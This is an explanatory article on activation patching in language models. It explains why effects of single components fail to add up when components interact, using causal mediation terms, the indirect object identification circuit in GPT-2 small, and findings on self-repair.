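# Splitting a patching effect among model components when components interact

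## Activation patching and the question of credit

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two similar prompts, copies some of the internal values from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard tool for localisation, which means finding the parts of a network behind a specific function.

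Researchers usually patch components one at a time and treat each resulting change in the model's output as that component's contribution. This works if the components act independently. In a language model they often interact, and then the individual changes don't add up to the change from patching the components together. Measuring each component's contribution then requires a rule for dividing the joint change, and more than one rule is defensible.

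### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computing itself and is the only way later layers receive the results of earlier ones.

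Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, gathers content according to those weights, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add.

After the heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

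A final linear map turns the residual stream at the last position into logits. Since the stream is a sum, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes each logit as a sum with one term for every head and every MLP. Each term covers only what that component writes directly to the output, so it is only part of the component's contribution. A head in layer 5, for example, also changes what every later layer reads. Patching the head measures both this indirect effect, which its term omits, and the direct one.

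Here, a component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole MLP layer, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

### Noising and denoising

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". The prompts are otherwise the same, including their grammar and the fact that a name comes next. Parts of the model that handle these shared features do the same thing in both runs, so swapping their outputs changes nothing. Patching therefore reveals only the parts that respond to which name occurs twice.

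Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of the chosen component with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, so that everything downstream responds to the change.
4. Compare the output with that of the undisturbed clean run.

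Denoising swaps the roles of the two prompts, so the researcher patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Noising shows which components the behaviour needs, and denoising shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and use logic gates to explain why. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising only one changes nothing, while denoising only one restores the behaviour completely. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss components that matter.

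### The metric

Patching experiments usually compare outputs by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". A head that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, which is useful for studying the choice between the two names. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, while probability is not. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This matters for assigning credit because two heads that each add a fixed amount to the logit difference, without influencing each other, would appear to interact if one measured their effects in probabilities.

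The logit difference can make a patch that merely damages the model look partly successful. With Nanda's pair of prompts, it goes from a negative value in the corrupted run to a positive value of about the same size in the clean run. Setting all logits to zero would therefore recover half of that gap while providing no information about the names. Zhang and Nanda report effects as a fraction of the gap, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run.

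### Single effects, joint effects and credit

Let N be the set of components under study, n of them in all, and let S be any subset. Write Y(S) for the metric of the clean run when the components in S carry their corrupted values and everything else computes as usual from whatever reaches it. Y(∅) is then the clean run with nothing patched. The notation comes from Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, who describe noising as the default way to measure component importance in transformers. Two definitions follow:

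- The single effect of component i is Y(∅) − Y({i}).
- The joint effect of a set S is Y(∅) − Y(S).

A positive effect means patching lowered the metric, so the component or set was helping. If N contains only the attention heads, Y(N) may differ from the corrupted run's metric, because the MLPs still receive information from the clean tokens. A denoising result may not equal any of the values Y(S), because a denoising run starts from the corrupted prompt and the components after the patch recompute from partly clean input.

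Computing each Y(S) takes one run of the model per pair of prompts. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a complete causal account requires all of them, because components may not combine linearly. For a small model with 144 heads, that would be about 2 × 10⁴³ runs per pair.

Single and joint effects are measurements, whereas credit is a number that some rule assigns to a component as its part in a joint effect. The rule may use any of the values Y(S), and the component's single effect is the simplest candidate for the credit. To divide the joint effect, the credits must sum to it, a requirement known as completeness.

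### What a score is for

Much of the disagreement over attribution scores seems to come from the fact that people want them for different jobs.

One use of a score is to predict how the output will change when a researcher disables part of the model, and an experiment can check that prediction. For a single component, the right score is its single effect, because that is the measured result of disabling it alone. Prediction is harder for sets of components that nobody has patched. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which scores pieces of a model's input, adds up the scores in a set to predict the effect of removing the whole set. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) applies a similar test to components. In one experiment on an image classifier, its scores had an average correlation above 0.75 with the measured results for most of the ablation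 sizes tried.

Scores can also be used to rank components when looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out most of a task on its own. The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) has a track for this. Only the order of the scores matters here, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Arora and colleagues define their scores as the order in which to add components to the circuit. They keep the top k, patch all the others with values from the other prompt, and measure how much of the logit difference survives. Their method led the benchmark's circuit leaderboard at publication, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, so scores can rank components very well without dividing the patching effect among them. A highly ranked component may also be dispensable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits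 for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation.

The remaining job is to divide a total, for example to say that a certain head accounts for a third of a behaviour. The sizes of the credits then matter and must add up to the total, and no single experiment measures them. Suppose two components have Y(∅) = 4, Y({A}) = Y({B}) = 3 and Y({A, B}) = 0. Knocking out either component alone lowers Y by 1, but knocking out both lowers it by 4. Credits of 1 and 1 rank the components the same way as credits of 2 and 2, but the sizes lead to different errors. The first pair predicts each single knockout correctly but adds up to only 2, while the second adds up to the joint effect but gets both single knockouts wrong.

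### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard test case for these questions is indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the John and Mary prompts. Each prompt introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of an object, and stops just before the recipient's name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56.

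A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a variant in which the patch reaches only selected later components. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table lists each head by layer and number, counting from zero.

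| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the repeated name, attend to its earlier occurrence and signal where it was |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
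| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name but write against it, lowering the logit difference |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference with every other head knocked out. It doesn't fully explain the behavior, though, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The choice of corrupted prompt also changes how large a head's effect appears. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that head 5.5 has the second-highest single effect of all 144 heads when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, but falls outside the top 26 when the prompt only swaps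 the two names.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues still regard the circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, partly because Wang and colleagues knocked out whole groups of heads as well as single ones. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads made up for the loss. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages spare capacity, but they did not test this.

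Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects such cases to an old problem in the philosophy of causation, using an example from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken without any one of the throws, so by a counterfactual test neither throw broke it. Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption: one cause produces the effect, and another would have produced it had the first been missing. In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of preemption in large language models, but of no established case of two components acting at once like the two rocks.

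Patching one component at a time causes problems in both cases. Suppose the metric is 4 in the clean run, stays at 4 when either head A or head B is patched alone, and falls to 0 when both are patched. The single effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 4, so the single effects don't show how much of the 4 is due to each head. An equal split seems fair if nothing distinguishes the two heads, but perhaps less fair if A normally produces the behaviour and B is only a backup. Giving each head the full 4, because either can sustain the behaviour alone, assigns a total of 8, which is twice the joint effect.

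## Why single-component effects do not add up

A made-up metric with two heads is enough to produce the discrepancy. Suppose that heads A and B are the only parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and that neither reads what the other writes. Each head outputs a single number, a for A and b for B, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The metric is

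m(a, b) = a + 2b + 4ab

The metric m is 7 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the joint effect of A and B is 7. Denoising A alone gives m(1, 0) = 1 and denoising B alone gives m(0, 1) = 2, so their denoising effects are 1 and 2. Noising A alone lowers the metric from 7 to m(0, 1) = 2, and noising B alone lowers it to m(1, 0) = 1, so their noising effects are 5 and 6.

The denoising effects sum to 3, which is 4 too low, and the noising effects sum to 11, which is 4 too high. Both errors come from the term 4ab, which is 4 when both heads have their clean values and 0 otherwise. Denoising one head leaves the other at 0, so the term stays at 0 and neither denoising effect includes it. Noising either head sets the term to 0, so both noising effects include the full 4.

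The same holds for any two heads that a researcher sets to either clean or corrupted. Every function of two such switches has the form c + pa + qb + rab, for some numbers c, p, q and r. The denoising effects are p and q, the noising effects are p + r and q + r, and the joint effect is p + q + r. One sum falls short by r and the other overshoots by r. Measuring r takes all four runs:

r = m(1, 1) − m(1, 0) − m(0, 1) + m(0, 0)

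This is the mixed second difference, the amount by which A's effect grows when B changes from corrupted to clean. It is also the amount by which B's effect grows when A changes.

Patching the heads in sequence produces effects that sum to 7. Noising A first lowers the metric by 5, and then noising B lowers it by the remaining 2. In the other order, B lowers it by 6 and A by 1. The effect assigned to whichever head is noised first includes the whole interaction of 4, and the four measurements give no reason to prefer one order over the other.

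### AND and OR

The product ab is an AND gate, because the metric is 1 only when both heads carry their clean values. The function a + b − ab is an OR gate, because one clean head is enough to make the metric 1.

| Metric | Joint effect | Denoising effects (A, B) | Noising effects (A, B) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b (plain sum) | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| ab (AND) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| a + b − ab (OR) | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
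| a + b − 2ab (XOR) | 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| a + 2b + 4ab | 7 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | +4 |

An OR gate fails only when A and B both carry corrupted values, so its failure is an AND of the two corruptions: a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Exchanging the clean and corrupted runs turns each gate into the other and also turns noising into denoising. Noising therefore gives the same result in the AND row as denoising gives in the OR row, and vice versa.

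With XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the heads is clean, each head's effect changes sign with the state of the other, so XOR fits neither cooperation nor redundancy. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use it as an example of such a sign change in a post on attributing behaviour to interactions. Each head has an effect of 1 when measured by denoising and −1 when measured by noising, although their joint effect is 0.

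Heimersheim and Nanda give a more realistic example of AND, a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head breaks the completion, but denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

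*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER is a plain sum. Noising misses parts of OR gates and denoising misses parts of AND gates, so the paper runs both searches and compares the results. A connection that only noising finds counts as part of an AND, and one that both find counts as part of an ADDER. This helps find the members of a circuit, but the labels don't record how large the effects are. In a + 2b + 4ab, both heads have nonzero effects under both methods, so the pair would look like an ADDER even though the product term contributes 4 of the total 7.

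### Every component has a bypass

In a transformer, a patched component always has something to interact with, even when the researcher patches nothing else. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers read the component's output together with everything that travels around the component, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the stream entering the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP, it is the stream that the MLP takes as input. In models such as Pythia, which run a layer's heads and MLP in parallel, a head's bypass also includes the output of that layer's MLP. In the Nobel example, the word "Peace" reaches the neuron through a bypass because it travels down the stream without passing through the head.

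Noising and denoising differ in the state of the bypass. Noising a component changes its output while the bypass stays clean, whereas denoising changes its output while the bypass stays corrupted. To write this down, let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one, and let Y(x, M(x′)) be the metric when the model runs on x but component M outputs its value from x′. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then define two quantities:

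- The pure indirect effect is PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′), which is exactly what denoising measures.
- The interaction between M and its bypass is INT = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′).

Adding PIE and INT gives Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)), which is the noising effect. For head A in the example, PIE is 1 and INT is 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4, so the noising effect is 5. A positive INT means that M has a larger effect on the metric when the rest of the model runs on the clean input than when it runs on the corrupted input.

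The total change between the two runs also includes the effect of the bypass alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′), and show that the total is PIE + PDE + INT. For head A, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the effect a treatment has through an intermediate variable from its remaining effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, and the entire benefit comes from the interaction. This cannot happen in linear models,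 where Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

The term "natural indirect effect" has different meanings in different papers. Pearl uses it for the quantity that denoising measures, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising effect, which includes INT. Epidemiologists call INT the mediated interaction. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that it can carry clinical information and object to its common treatment as a statistical nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of INT in language models.

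### INT as curvature

INT also has a geometric form, which shows what makes it large or small. Let z be the residual stream at the point where M writes to it, and let Ψ(z) be the metric that the rest of the model computes from z. Let z′ be the value of z in the corrupted run. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt shifts M's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs in the definition of INT then put the stream at the corners of a parallelogram P:

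| | Bypass corrupted | Bypass clean |
|---|---|---|
| **M corrupted** | z′ | z′ + δ_B |
| **M clean** | z′ + δ_M | z′ + δ_M + δ_B |

The noising effect is the change in Ψ along the side of P where the bypass is clean, and the denoising effect is the change along the opposite side. Each change is the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M, added up along the side. INT is the difference between the two, so it depends on how that slope varies as one crosses P in the direction δ_B. A slope's rate of change is a second derivative. By integrating in both directions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain

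INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average over P of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. In the example with two heads, the mixed second derivative of a + 2b + 4ab is 4 everywhere and both shifts are 1, so INT is 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. The formula also gives an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max over P of ‖∇²Ψ‖

The first two factors are the lengths of the shifts, and the last is the largest curvature anywhere in P. INT is therefore zero if changing the prompt moves only the component or only the bypass. It is also zero if Ψ is affine on P (a constant plus a weighted sum), because such a function has no curvature.

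INT also vanishes under a weaker condition, that Ψ is additively separable on P, meaning it is the sum of a function of the movement a along δ_M and a function of the movement b along δ_B. For example, the metric a² + b³ is curved in both directions, but neither head changes the other's effect. None of these conditions is necessary for INT to vanish, since positive curvature in one part of P can cancel negative curvature in another.

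The bound explains why similar prompts produce small interactions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) found that the direct and indirect effects for gender bias in GPT-2 nearly summed to the total, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the prompts in the attention experiments differed by a single pronoun, so both shifts were small. When they gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted values, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

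Separability explains why interactions are rare in transformers compiled from hand-written programs with a tool called Tracr. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching one variable rarely changes the effect of patching another. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was zero, up to rounding error, for every component and input pair they tested. Good performance on compiled models is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method can handle interactions.

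Trained language models are nonlinear in several ways. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a large contribution from one head can scale down another's, even when both heads write only to the output. Attention multiplies vectors computed from the stream at different positions, and MLP neurons apply nonlinear functions.

The resulting curvature is hard to quantify. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives a similar double integral for components in two different layers and observes that the condition "nearly affine" has so far been only qualitative. To make it quantitative for attention, Khemais derives a bound on how strongly a head's output responds to a change at one token. The bound held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It applies only near the activations of a particular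 run, because attention's sensitivity is unbounded over all possible inputs. Khemais has also not combined the bounds for successive layers, so they don't yet give a usable bound for two heads several layers apart.

### Expanding a joint effect

INT describes one component against everything around it. When a researcher patches several components together, they also interact with one another. For a pair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with the cross-component interaction

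xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

where Y(S) is again the metric of the clean run with the components in S noised. This is the joint effect of the pair minus the sum of its two single effects. In the example with two heads, xINT is 2 + 1 − 0 − 7 = −4, and the single effects of 5 and 6 plus −4 make 7.

Larger sets need further terms. For any set C of patched components, the joint effect is

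Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ [Y(∅) − Y({M})] + Σ xINT(T)

where the first sum runs over the components M in C, and the second over all subsets T of C with at least two members. The general definition is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

with R running over all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself. In effect, xINT(T) is the part of T's joint effect that remains after one subtracts the single effects and the interaction terms of all smaller subsets. The expansion is exact for every network, because each term is defined as whatever the earlier terms leave over.

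Single effects and pair terms do not always account for the joint effect. Suppose three heads do the same job and any one of them can keep the metric at 1. Noising one or two heads changes nothing, so every single effect and pair term is 0. Noising all three lowers the metric to 0, so the term for the triple is 1 and accounts for the entire joint effect. Testing only single heads and pairs would miss this effect.

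Each single effect is PIE + INT, so the joint effect also equals the sum of every PIE, every INT and every xINT. In the example, this is (1 + 2) + (4 + 4) − 4 = 7. Each head's noising effect includes the interaction of 4, so their sum includes it twice, and the negative xINT removes the duplicate.

INT and −xINT are equal in this example only because each head is the other's entire bypass. In a real model, INT covers everything that responds to the change of prompt, while xINT covers only the patched components, with the rest of the model running on the clean prompt. The two can even suggest different relationships. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the induction heads and the negative name movers in the IOI circuit all have positive INT, but that xINT with the S-inhibition heads is negative for the induction heads and positive for the negative name movers.

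### The sign of the pair term

The pair term xINT has the opposite sign to the mixed second difference r because xINT counts damage starting from the clean run. An AND has r = +1 and xINT = −1, and an OR has r = −1 and xINT = +1. In an AND, noising one head already does all the damage, so noising both does less damage than the sum of the single effects. In an OR, noising one head does nothing but noising both breaks the behaviour, so the pair does more damage than that sum.

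If a researcher instead starts from the corrupted run and measures what denoising restores, the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is +1 for the AND and −1 for the OR, the same as r. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reading of interaction scores, in which positive means synergy and negative means redundancy. That reading works for r and the denoising term, but when applied to xINT it labels every AND as redundant and every OR as synergistic.

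In one task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated two early MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The pair term, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the two single drops, is therefore about +0.216. This fits an OR better than synergy, the usual reading of a positive pair term, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other.

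### Counting the terms

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The full expansion has an interaction term for every subset of two or more heads, or 2¹⁴⁴ − 145 terms in total. Measuring every pair term takes 10,441 runs for each pair of prompts: one clean run, 144 runs with a single head noised and 10,296 with two. This is feasible for a small model, but it leaves out interactions among three or more heads. Restricting the analysis to the 26 heads of the IOI circuit still leaves about 67 million terms, and it assumes that someone has already found the right heads.

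A check that takes less compute, which MacLeod and colleagues recommend, is to ablate a set of heads together and compare the effect with the sum of their individual effects. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, although the test doesn't identify which ones. If they agree, the heads may still have interactions that cancel.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets more detail with a modest number of model evaluations. It measures a head's effect twice, in the intact model and after removing a chosen set of other heads, and proves that the difference equals the sum of all interaction terms, of every order, that link the head to the removed set. With the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the removed set, a researcher could test each of the other 141 heads using 284 evaluations per prompt. This would detect a backup head even if its effect in the intact model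 were zero. Each head still gets only one sum, so the method doesn't separate the head's interaction with one name mover from its interaction with all three.

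## How large interactions are in language models

A head's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus INT, its interaction with the rest of the model. If INT were zero for every head, noising and denoising would give identical scores and therefore the same ranking of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore patched every attention head in both directions, averaged the effects over many prompts, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

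| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (the years of a war) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In GPT-2 small, the rankings agree best when the two prompts are most alike. The agreement prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, while the three-name prompts replace every name and remove the repetition that the task depends on. This pattern fits the curvature bound on INT. Similarity can't explain the further drop in the larger models, since the tasks are the same. A rank correlation gives a head with almost no effect the same weight as a name mover, so a low correlation doesn't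 measure how far apart the two methods are in logits.

Using similar prompts shrinks the gap but can hide what some heads do. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. In this case, noising leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26.

Models compiled with Tracr have even less interaction. Of the 129 programs, 99 showed none beyond rounding error. In a compiled program, INT can be nonzero only if some operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

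### Single heads in the IOI circuit

Some differences between individual heads are very large, which the rank correlations do not show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured effects on the logit difference for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with three-name corruption. The table shows 11 of the 26 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
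| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.361 | −0.359 | +0.002 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 |
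| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | +0.021 |

Adding head 9.9's clean output to the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 9.6's effect changes sign between the two methods. Denoising suggests that this head is the second most helpful in the model, while noising suggests that the model does better without it.

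The name movers have negative INT because their effect shrinks when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Some other heads then copy the same name, and others respond to the name movers' output. The four backup heads most similar to name movers show the same pattern, with their ranks falling from 4–12 under denoising to 15–128 under noising.

The heads that detect the repeated name have positive INT and almost no denoising effect. A duplicate-token or induction head helps only if later heads pass its signal to the name movers, and in the corrupted run the rest of that chain processes a prompt in which no name repeats. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only head 5.5 does by denoising effect, at rank 19. The S-inhibition heads follow the same pattern, though some have a modest denoising effect, up to 0.25.

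Negative name movers have a negative denoising effect and a positive INT, so they do less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one. The difference is 0.365 for head 10.7 and close to zero for head 11.10.

All these figures are averages, and the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's average INT may therefore differ greatly from its INT on a particular prompt.

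### Pairs and whole groups

INT combines a head's interactions with everything else, so two heads can have the same sign of INT for different reasons. The pair term xINT, which is the joint effect of two heads minus the sum of their single effects, helps to separate these reasons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured xINT between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 values were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, as one would expect of heads that work in series, because disrupting one head leaves less for disrupting another to damage.

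All eight pair terms between the S-inhibition heads and the two negative name movers were positive, up to +0.630. The negative name movers do harm only to the extent that the S-inhibition heads are working. Ablating head 8.6 changes the effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of head 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41.

Interactions between larger groups can be even bigger. Noising the 26 circuit heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model.

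The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this result. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Noising them once the circuit is disabled raises it by 1.08, so they now push towards the wrong name. This change of about 2.52 is the interaction between the circuit and the other heads, and it is larger than the effect of those heads on their own. Measuring their effect only in the intact model would therefore give the wrong sign for the damaged one.

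MLPs also interact. An earlier analysis of the greater-than task described the first few MLPs as mostly a chain in which each one relies on those before it. The pair terms between MLP 0 and MLPs 1, 2 and 3 fit this, at −0.286, −0.391 and −0.361 respectively. However, MLP 2 has a positive pair term with MLP 3 (+0.134) and with MLP 1, so its function seems to overlap with both.

### Self-repair

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 were an early example of self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Self-repair is a form of interaction because the effect of the later component depends on the state of the earlier one. Patching a component measures only the damage that remains after later components compensate, so self-repair also makes single effects too small.

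In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared the resulting drop in the top token's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to that logit. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

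Two changes accounted for the difference. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was removed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The result also weakened Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout causes backup behaviour, because this model was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout might still have contributed in GPT-2, but a model doesn't need it to develop self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour robustness, though they did not test this.

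Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested less specialized conditions than factual prompts and whole-layer ablations. They ablated individual heads on ordinary text from the training data, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head lowers its direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

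Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation.

Some of it doesn't involve any other head or MLP. Just before the output, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

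Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in the logit is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Part of the remainder comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, and these sets differ between prompts.

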